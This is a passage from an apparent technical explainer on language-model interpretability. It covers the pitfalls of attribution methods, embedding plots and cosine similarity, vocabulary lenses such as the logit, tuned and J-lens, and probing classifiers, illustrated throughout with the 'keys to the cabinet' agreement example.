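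Hase and colleagues also found a practical problem with averaging over likely replacement words. When they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in a text at random, the model's accuracy with this method was regularly more than 10 percentage points lower than with the best method, which was either using a mask marker or hiding the words from attention. They take this as a sign that the filled-in texts were stranger to the model. But the new words can also change what a text means, and a changed answer is then not an error. The result is a good reason not to fill in half a text this way, but a weaker reason not to replace a single word.

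No replacement is neutral, and Amara and colleagues call the choice of replacement an "unresolved question" for text generation. A researcher with a specific question can at least choose a replacement that fits it, such as "key" for "keys" to test the effect of grammatical number.

### Removing and retraining

A researcher can also make the gaps normal by training a new model on examples that contain them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this as a way to test attribution methods on images. They call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

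1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, say half, with a uniform color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the method was at finding informative pixels.

A network that classified 76.7% of ordinary images correctly got only 0.5% right after 90% of the pixels in each image were removed at random. A new network trained on such images reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still contained enough information to recognize most objects. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from how unfamiliar the images were. Three common attribution methods looked effective without retraining, but in ROAR, which retrains the network, they did no better than choosing pixels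 at random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of ROAR. It trains a new network, which may not rely on the same pixels as the one under study. And if two parts of an image contain the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy, even if the original network relied on it heavily. They also made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, which would take too much computation with a large language model.

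ROAR scores can also improve when the explanation contains no more information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps of pixel scores before removing any pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it gave better ROAR results in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is likely because blurring groups the removed pixels into larger gaps, which are harder for a network to fill in from the surrounding pixels. When Song et al. removed half the pixels of bird photographs at random, a retrained network still got 71% right, but when they removed one random rectangle of the same total area, it got 28% right. These experiments used only images, so they don't show how large the bias would be for text, where neighboring words are harder to guess.

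Training the model once, on texts with many different gaps, avoids most of this computation. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, while accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of their training examples. They could then test an attribution method on the model itself by masking its top-ranked words and checking whether performance fell further than when they masked random words. In their tests on 16 datasets, methods that mask words were generally more faithful than methods that use gradients.

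In one experiment by Hase and colleagues, a program searched for the words whose removal would most reduce a model's confidence in its answers to yes-or-no questions. Removing them lowered confidence by an average of 56 percentage points in an ordinary model, but by only 32 in a model trained on text with gaps. Much of the apparent importance of those words in the ordinary model probably came from its erratic reaction to missing text.

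Training the model on text with gaps is the best of these repairs for someone who can do so and is willing to use the retrained version. It can't explain a chatbot that is already in use. Someone who can't train the model is better off using natural replacements or removing whole sentences, which leaves the grammar of the remaining text intact.

### Questions reduced to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction. It deletes the word with the lowest importance score, recalculates the scores and repeats this as long as the model gives the same answer. One would expect the important words to remain.

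One network read a passage about Nikola Tesla, who took money from John Jacob Astor to develop a lighting system but spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the network answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to "did", and the network gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across the reading test, the reduced questions averaged 2.3 words. People scored 32 out of 100 on them, compared with 81 on the full questions. When asked to choose between a reduced question and one with words deleted at random, people chose the reduced one only 54% of the time.

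Another passage mentions two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and where each practiced. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the network's confidence hardly changed. A low score for "Broncos" is a correct explanation, because the network picked the right place without using the team's name.

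Deleting one word at a time shows only how small changes to the full question affect the network's output. The resulting scores are misleading when they look sensible, because a reader who sees the method highlight the words a person would choose will naturally assume that the network needs them. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, "advertisement" was the most important word of a question but became the least important after one other, supposedly unimportant word was removed.

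Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a network to be unsure about nonsense. They therefore continued training with an additional goal:

Σ log *f*(correct answer | full input) + λ Σ *H*(*f* | reduced input)

*H* is entropy, which is highest when the network assigns every answer the same probability, and λ is the weight given to the entropy term. Accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same, and the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The repair is partial, because the average grew only from 1.5 to 2.2 words on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

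These networks predate today's language models. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction to a sentiment classifier built on BERT, and most of the reduced inputs it discusses made sense. However, the procedure could not delete the words naming the thing under review, and the paper discusses only selected examples. Large language models may well be less prone to this failure, but neither study can show that.

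### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 of 25 data scientists had run into this at work. They were concerned when the top features differed between methods, when the features were ranked differently, or when a feature counted for the outcome under one method and against it under another. Differences in the scores alone didn't bother them, since nearly all thought that scores from different methods weren't comparable.

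Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on several kinds of data. For text, they used a network that sorts news articles by topic, and looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were in the same position on both lists. This is a strict measure, since two random rankings of 44 words would agree on only about 2% of positions. When position was ignored, the overlap reached 61% for two closely related gradient methods, compared with 25% expected by chance.

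Disagreement was milder when LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large regions of an image. Their top regions overlapped by 95%. Krishna and colleagues suspect that disagreement grows with the number of features and the model's complexity. If so, disagreement should be close to its worst for large language models given long prompts.

Later work on language models supports the same conclusion. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used each method to pick the most important words in a text, then had a second model rewrite those words to try to change Gemma-2b's answer. They started with 10% of the words and increased the share until the answer changed or they reached 50%. On film reviews, with the version of Gemma trained for the task, the second model rewrote 33% to 37% of the text when the important words were found by deleting one word at a time. It rewrote 44% to 46% when they were chosen by Kernel SHAP or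 at random. Because their results differed, the two methods must often have picked different words. On news articles, no method beat random choice by more than about three percentage points. Simple methods also worked less well on the instruction-following version, which makes them less promising for explaining chatbots.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as deletion and Shapley values did on "not bad". A user who knows what each method measures can choose between them. But when Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, in 86% of the answers people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to choose.

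*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more. This could help if it makes the models simpler, since these methods tend to agree on models that are close to linear. But agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because methods with similar flaws can give the same wrong answer.

### What Shapley values cannot guarantee

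In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), the problem is a mathematical one that no better estimate can fix. The main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- *Completeness:* the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for some baseline, such as an empty text or the training data.
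- *Linearity:* if the model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients, which add up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes inputs some distance from the one under study, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near that input and another way farther away. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

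A model with one feature is enough to see the difficulty. Suppose a bank scores loan applications by income, the baseline is an income of 0 with a score of 0, and an applicant with an income of 1 gets a score of 1. Completeness forces income to have an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1. Now compare two models that fit these facts:

- In model A, the score equals the income, so earning a little more raises it.
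- In model B, the score climbs to 2 at an income of 0.5 and then falls steadily, passing through 1 at an income of 1. Earning a little more lowers it.

The applicant gets the same attribution from both and cannot tell from it whether a raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result: for any behavior near an input and any attribution, some model in the family has both. So if someone uses only the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls, their guaranteed rates of being right in the two cases add up to at most 100%, which flipping a coin also achieves.

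This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on real networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every test, Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and whether a feature mattered locally at all. Gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method worked well on images. The image tests were harsh because they examined single pixels, and none of the experiments used text.

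The theorem rules out some popular interpretations of Shapley values, though it does not make the values themselves wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that a clinical trial's entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. A reader could easily make the same mistake with the Shapley value of 0 for "bad" in "not bad" and conclude that the word has no effect.

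Someone with a specific question can often test it directly. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on many altered inputs, and they calculate how many are needed. Suppose we want to know whether moving one feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1%, and the output can change no faster than the feature does. If it can, each random test has at least a 40% chance of revealing it, so the chance that five tests all miss it is at most 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and for ten features it is roughly 20,000.

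Two runs of the cabinet sentence, one with "keys" and one with "key", are enough to show whether the first noun's number affects the verb.

### Same outputs, different workings

Even a perfect account of how a model's output depends on its input might not explain how the model works. The network that adds numbers modulo 113 turns them into points on a circle and combines the angles. A program could give identical answers by looking them up in a table of all 12,769 pairs. Deletion scores, LIME and Shapley values use only the outputs, so they would be the same for the network and the table.

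A simple model can closely imitate a complicated one without reaching its outputs in the same way. Luo and colleagues point out that people often assume otherwise.

For some purposes the difference in mechanism doesn't matter. If changing the name in a prompt changes a chatbot's legal advice, its developer has a problem whatever the mechanism. The difference matters more when people want to predict what a model will do with inputs nobody has tried. The right test sentence can distinguish a language model that finds the subject from one that just uses the first noun, but only if someone thinks of that sentence. No sum would distinguish the adding network from the table, so a researcher has to look at the numbers inside to tell them apart.

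## What do pictures and measurements of embeddings show, and what do they hide?

A researcher with access to a model's hidden states can treat each one as a point in space, with one coordinate per number. If the model handles two texts similarly, their points may lie close together. The researcher can measure the distance between points, plot them in two dimensions, or translate a single point into words. Several well-known findings about language models began with such plots, but some of the patterns people see in them come from the plotting method.

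### From hidden states to a plot

Making a plot usually takes five steps:

1. Run the model on many texts and record the hidden state of one token in each, at one layer.
2. Choose a measure of distance.
3. Reduce each vector to two numbers.
4. Color the points by a property that is already known, such as whether the subject is plural.
5. Look for groups or shapes and work out what they mean.

For the second step, researchers use either ordinary straight-line distance or cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

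cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

The oldest common method for the third step is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction *w*, a vector of length 1, that maximizes the variance of *w* · *x* over all the points *x*. Then it finds the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to the first. The plot is like a shadow of the cloud of points, cast from the angle that spreads the shadow out most.

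Two newer methods give up on large distances and try to keep neighbors together. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It turns the distances between the original vectors into probabilities *p* that two points are neighbors, does the same for the drawing to get probabilities *q*, and moves the drawn points around to minimize

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

This sum gets large when *p* is high and *q* is low, so separating two true neighbors raises it much more than drawing two points that aren't neighbors side by side. A setting called perplexity determines roughly how many neighbors each point has.

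UMAP, from 2018, links every point to its nearest neighbors, often 15. It then pulls linked points together in the drawing and pushes unlinked points apart.

### What a flat drawing loses

Suppose four words are all equally different from one another. Three points on paper can be equally far apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four cannot. The four points need three dimensions, where they form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces.

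PCA has to flatten this pyramid, and its choice of view is arbitrary because the points spread out equally in every direction. In one view the points form a square, with two of the six distances correct and the other four shrunk to 71% of their true length. In another they form a triangle with the fourth point in the middle, so one word appears to be a mixture of the other three. Both plots keep two thirds of the variance. With twelve equally different words, a flat plot keeps only two elevenths, or 18%. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which is more than enough for such arrangements.

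t-SNE can also create groups that don't exist. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson drew 500 random points from a single featureless cloud in 100 dimensions. With a perplexity of 2, the plot showed what looked like distinct clusters. They also made three real clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another. One perplexity setting reproduced this difference when each cluster had 50 points, but none of the settings they tried did so with 200 points each. A reader of a t-SNE plot therefore shouldn't conclude anything from the gap between two clusters, or from how large a cluster looks. UMAP has the same weakness to a considerable extent, and for both methods the overall layout depends heavily on where the points start.

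As a precaution, researchers can repeat the plot with several settings and check any interesting group against distances in the original space, although those distances can also be misleading.

### When cosine similarity misleads

The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, −1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, so they look practically identical, but without the first coordinate they are exact opposites.

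*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that in real language models such as BERT and GPT-2, a few coordinates, often just one to three, dominated cosine similarity. These were not the coordinates that mattered most to the models' behavior. Researchers can easily correct for this by rescaling every coordinate to have the same average and spread across many texts, which prevents any single coordinate from dominating.

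A harder problem arises when training leaves the scale of the coordinates undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, using simple linear models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of their vectors. Two films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, all the predictions stay the same, but the two films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8. If we instead divide the film coordinate by 3 and multiply the user coordinate by 3, the cosine becomes −0.8.

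Under one common penalty on large weights, all these versions do equally well in training, so the cosine is arbitrary. Under another, the solution is unique and the cosine is no longer arbitrary. The proof covers only linear models, but many language models have a similar freedom at the output. They multiply each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned number just before comparing the hidden state with the vocabulary vectors. Doubling one of these numbers and halving the matching coordinate of every vocabulary vector would change the cosines between words but not the model's predictions.

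### Clusters, circles and curves

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) contains an early and influential analysis of this kind. Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in thousands of two- and three-word sentences built from 29 words. The input vectors were all equally different from one another, so they did not encode that "cat" has more in common with "dog" than with "break". Elman averaged the network's hidden states for each word and grouped the averages into a tree by distance. The tree separated nouns from verbs, then living things from objects, and people from animals. When he replaced "man" with a made-up word, "zog", the hidden states for "zog" fell where those for "man" had been. The network had evidently grouped words by the words that appear around them. Elman did not test whether altering the hidden states changed the predictions, so the tree shows which distinctions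 those states contained but not how the network used them.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders and PCA to find circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on which the days of the week lie in calendar order. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, so a plot of only the first two might not have shown it.

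They then tested whether models use the circle, with questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the hidden state for the day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in that hidden state to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did, so the circle contains information that these two models use. GPT-2 has the circles as well, and a plot of them would look just as impressive, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about what guessing would achieve.

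*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions using the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, rather than by turning around the circle like the network that adds numbers modulo 113. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the earlier intervention, because moving a point around the circle changes which day or month the model starts from, and the model can still do the addition elsewhere.

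### Why calendar words form a circle

If a model doesn't use the circle to add, we might wonder why it has one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such shapes to how often words occur near each other. Simple word embeddings, which learn nothing except these frequencies, also arrange the months in a circle. The dot product of two word vectors in such a model approximates

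log( *P*(both words) / (*P*(first) × *P*(second)) )

which measures how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. For months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

The four seasons show why this leads to a circle. Suppose each season's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite season. PCA then places winter, spring, summer and autumn in order at the corners of a square, so they are evenly spaced around a circle. This two-dimensional picture contains 91% of the variance. If every pair of seasons had the same dot product, they would form the tetrahedron again, with no order. The circle therefore appears because neighboring seasons resemble each other more than opposite ones do.

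Karkada and colleagues proved this for any number of evenly spaced items. They also found that the circle remains when they remove every sentence that mentions two months together, because many other words vary with the time of year and preserve the same pattern. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why embeddings of musical chords reproduce the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. A striking shape in a language model may therefore reflect a regularity in its training text, and by itself reveals little about how the model computes anything.

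### A ring or seven separate points

A circle drawn through seven points also suggests that the positions between them have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the point for Monday slightly toward Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in more detail, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B.

They found that the time of day shifts the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. When they gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's point halfway to the next day's, the predicted time changed by about a minute. Moving the point the same distance off the ring, in a direction taken from examples of early and late times, changed the predicted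 time by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also plotted the hidden states for weekday names in nearly 33,000 snippets of web text. The points for each day were widely scattered, mostly because of the rest of the snippet. This scatter filled much of the space between days and made the plot look like good evidence for a continuous ring. To remove the effect of the surrounding text, the researchers substituted all seven weekdays into each snippet in turn and subtracted the average of the seven hidden states. This left seven separate clusters. Weekdays are discrete, however, so this result may not carry over to continuous quantities.

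### A curve that counts characters

One such quantity is the length of a line of text. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that continues such a document has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. For each character position from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's hidden states over tokens at that position in a line. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and their first six principal components contain 95% of their variance.

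The researchers could easily have missed the curve, because a straight-line fit predicts the character count from the hidden state very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). From that fit alone, they might have concluded that the model stores the count as a position along one direction. Unlike a straight line, the curve lets the model keep distant counts clearly apart. Giving every count its own direction would do this too, but would take 150 dimensions.

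In this case, interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues set the curve's main directions to zero, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count with a different one, editing only the six dimensions, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed. They also found that some of the model's attention components rotate the curve for the current position so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width. The match is strongest when a certain number of characters remain in the line. That number differs between components, so several together give a precise estimate of how many remain.

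This is a much better explanation than a plot alone could provide, but it took a lot of work. It also worked partly because the researchers knew which quantity to look for, whereas many concepts have no obvious scale to color the points by.

### A direction that changes its meaning

Researchers often try to work out what a direction in a model's hidden states represents by looking at the texts that lie farthest along it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with several collections of text. Within one collection, the top sentences often had an obvious theme, but the theme was usually different for the same neuron or direction in another collection.

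The same direction in an embedding can seem to represent different things in different datasets, even when there are only two coordinates. For example, the first coordinate might be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and the second might be 1 for formal writing and 0 for casual writing. In a collection of legal documents, all the texts are formal, so the sum of the coordinates varies only with the subject's number, and the direction that adds them seems to represent "plural". In a collection of sentences with singular subjects, the same direction seems to represent "formal". Neither description is right for text in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, because a typical collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences.

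### Plotting "cabinet"

To make a plot for our example, we could take pairs of sentence beginnings that all end in the same word, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", or "The label on the cabinet" and "The labels on the cabinet". We record the hidden state at "cabinet" and plot it in red if the subject is singular and blue if plural. Before the first layer, every point is in the same place, so any spread in later layers must come from the earlier words.

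The plot might mix red and blue dots even if the model represents the subject's number perfectly. Suppose that differences in topic, such as keys versus labels, spread the points along two directions with variances of 9 and 4, while number shifts them by +1 or −1 along a third, for a variance of 1. PCA keeps the two topic directions and drops the third, so the plot captures 93% of the variance but shows nothing about number. t-SNE might do no better, since "key" and "keys" would be close neighbors and appear as a red dot next to a blue one.

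We could fix this as Gupta and colleagues did, by subtracting the average of each pair, which removes the topic and leaves only the difference between singular and plural. If the colors now separate, the hidden state at "cabinet" contains something that distinguishes "keys" from "key". As with tests of the output, this could be the number of the subject or just of the first noun. Beginnings like "The keys that the cabinet" would be less useful for telling these two explanations apart here, because the model still needs information about "keys" for a later verb.

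If the colors stay mixed, the embeddings may still contain the information in a form the plot doesn't show. A trained classifier is a better way to check because it can search all the dimensions at once.

### Reading a hidden state as words

A vocabulary lens needs neither a plot nor a list of properties to look for. It turns a hidden state into a ranked list of tokens, using the matrix *U* with which the model itself converts its final hidden state into scores for the vocabulary. The three best-known lenses differ in what they do to an earlier hidden state *h* before applying *U*. If we leave out a normalization step, their scores are:

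| Lens | Scores for the vocabulary |
|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | *Uh* |
| Tuned lens (2023) | *U*(*Ah* + *b*) |
| J-lens (2026) | *UJh* |

The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist, applies *U* directly to a hidden state. This makes some sense because a hidden state is a running total, so it may already contain part of the eventual answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 12-layer model reads "A B C A B". The correct continuation, "C", enters the top 20 at layer 6 and rises to first place by the last layer.

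But an early layer may store the same information in different directions from the final layer, in which case the logit lens produces nonsense. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the tuned lens's developers found the logit lens biased toward certain tokens and unreliable in early layers. It failed completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens therefore learns a translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix *A* and a vector *b* trained to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. This objective favors a lens that predicts the output before the model has computed it. Suppose the hidden state at "cabinet" encodes a plural subject at layer 10, but the model doesn't compute that the verb should be "are" until layer 20. The tuned lens can learn that plural subjects usually lead to "are" and display "are" at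 layer 10.

### The J-lens

Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It relies on how the model responds to small changes, which helps it avoid guessing ahead. For a given text, a table of numbers called a Jacobian records how much each number in a final hidden state would change if one of the numbers in an earlier hidden state changed slightly. The matrix *J* is the average of these tables over about a thousand texts, counting effects on the current token and on all later ones:

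*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, token *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, token *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

A high score for "orange" means that strengthening this hidden state would, in an average context, make the model more likely to output "orange" now or later.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither number appeared in the text. When the model had to count characters silently, the lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line.

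The researchers also asked the model to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the lens. After they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby.

A related experiment split each of the model's vectors for whole concepts into a part that the lens could express with a few tokens and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Yet swapping only that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when only the remainder was swapped. This is a good reason to be suspicious of plots that rank directions by variance, as PCA does.

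The J-lens can only show concepts that have a token of their own, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. In roughly the first third of the model its output is mostly noise, and in the last few layers it shows only the token the model is about to produce. Even in the layers between, some lists make no sense to anyone.

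The model's vocabulary also limits what the lens can show. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. At the end of ambiguous sentences, such as a line that could be prose or poetry, the lens often showed phrases meaning "what does it mean". An English vocabulary has no single token for that, so the lens might miss the same state in another model. The review describes the lens as useful for coming up with hypotheses but less useful for confirming them.

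A commenter on the review tested this by using the J-lens to detect when a model was silently following hints. The lens did a little better than a method that only counts the words in the text, but not by the margin the commenter had set in advance. But it stayed at chance on control examples with nothing to detect, where the review had expected false positives.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token in all 11 tested layers of the smallest GPT-2. It was also worse at predicting later tokens, which should have been its strength. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so this is weak evidence against the results on Claude. The post also points out that a lens can score well by ranking common tokens such as commas highly, whatever the hidden state contains, so the token lists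 are worth reading as well as the scores.

A word's absence from the lens is weak evidence too. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked it to name the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens while Claude read the passage. When they asked only for the next word, "adjective" never appeared, although Claude correctly produced one. Similarly, a model could read "The keys to the cabinet" and continue with "are" without "plural" appearing in the lens.

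## What can a probing classifier find inside a model?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's hidden states, while the model itself stays fixed. A researcher can use one to look for plural number as a model processes "The keys to the cabinet", even if a vocabulary lens never displays the word "plural". If the probe predicts the property well on new text, that information can be decoded from the hidden states. Probing has produced some of the best-known findings about language models, but researchers have long disagreed about whether a probe's success reflects what the model represents or what the probe itself has learned.

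### Training a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the standard procedure, which has six steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights cannot change.
2. Collect texts and label each one with the property, for instance "singular subject" or "plural subject".
3. Run the model on the texts and record its hidden states at one layer.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from some of these hidden states.
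5. Measure its accuracy on texts it has not seen.
6. Compare the result with baselines.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For a property with two values, it computes

p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels more probable. The small model that predicted "are" from two facts about the text used the same formula, but here the inputs are the thousands of numbers in a hidden state.

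A linear probe is trained on labels to find a direction that separates singular from plural, so it can find one that a plot would miss. In the earlier plotting example, PCA dropped the direction that encoded the subject's number, but a linear probe would put all its weight on that direction.

If 90% of the labels are "singular", a probe can reach 90% accuracy without using the hidden states at all, so researchers compare its accuracy with the score for always guessing the most common label. They also train the same kind of probe on static word embeddings, which ignore context, and on a copy of the model with random weights. Probes trained on the random copy often score surprisingly high because it still mixes information from neighboring words into each hidden state, and the probe can use that information.

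### The subject's number at "cabinet"

For our example, we could collect sentence beginnings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The label on the cabinet", half of them with plural subjects, and train a probe on the hidden state at "cabinet". Before the first layer, this hidden state is the same in every text, so the probe will be right only half the time.

The meaning of a good score depends on the test sentences. In beginnings like "Behind the doors the key to the cabinet", the first noun is plural but the subject, "key", is singular, so a probe that answers "plural" has picked up the number of the first noun. The test should also include subjects that never appeared in the probe's training data, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognizing individual words, and subjects like "children" and "bus", so that it cannot rely on a final "s".

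Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, ran a similar experiment on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates its state after each. They trained probes to predict whether a sentence's verb was singular or plural from the network's state at each word. Probes on the upper of the network's two layers averaged 90% accuracy on sentences where the network later gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and 62% on sentences where it gave the wrong form a higher probability.

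Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each position in sentences with five words between subject and verb, the third of which was an attractor like "cabinet". Accuracy dipped only slightly at the attractor when the network went on to choose correctly, but fell below chance on the two words after it when the network went on to choose wrongly. They took this to mean that the information was gone, but a probe that does worse than chance is still picking up something, presumably the attractor's number. Accuracy in the sentences the network got wrong was also lower at the subject itself, so part of the problem began before the network reached the attractor.

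A probe trained at the subject did poorly at later positions, although probes trained at those later positions worked well at one another's. The network apparently stored grammatical number in one form at the subject and another afterwards. Someone who trained a probe at "keys" and applied it at "cabinet" might wrongly conclude that the model no longer stored the number.

A transformer can leave information about number at "keys" until a later layer, because attention at later positions can still fetch it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) masked the verb in BERT's input and found that the hidden state at the verb's position gained information about number over the first seven layers, until a linear probe could remove nearly all the uncertainty. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports that when the sentence has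 no redundant cues to number, BERT's encoding of number stays tied to the subject's position until layer 9. A probe at "cabinet" could therefore fail to find the subject's number in the early layers of a model that later gets the verb right.

### Finding syntax in translation models and BERT

According to Belinkov, the first probing studies, in 2015, trained classifiers on static word embeddings. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the idea to neural machine translation, predicting grammatical properties from the hidden states of a translation network. Some earlier translation systems had syntax built in, but this network was trained end to end without being given any, so they asked "What kind of syntactic information is learned, and how much?"

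In 2019 Hewitt and Manning looked for whole syntax trees using a method they called a structural probe, which Hewitt (2024) describes in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*. In a syntax tree, every word except the main one depends on another word. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" depends on "are", "to" depends on "keys", and "cabinet" depends on "to". So "keys" is one step from the verb in the tree and "cabinet" is three, although "cabinet" is right next to the verb in the sentence. A model whose hidden states reflected these distances could correctly match the verb to "keys", the nearest noun in the tree.

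The structural probe is a matrix *B* that transforms the hidden states of words *i* and *j* before measuring the squared distance between them:

*d*(*i*, *j*)² = |*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)|²

Training adjusts *B* to bring this number as close as possible to the number of steps between the two words, across all pairs of words in many sentences. The distance is squared because squared distances can reproduce a tree exactly. If every link in the tree has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. The points for "cabinet" and "are" would be √3 apart, giving a squared distance of 3.

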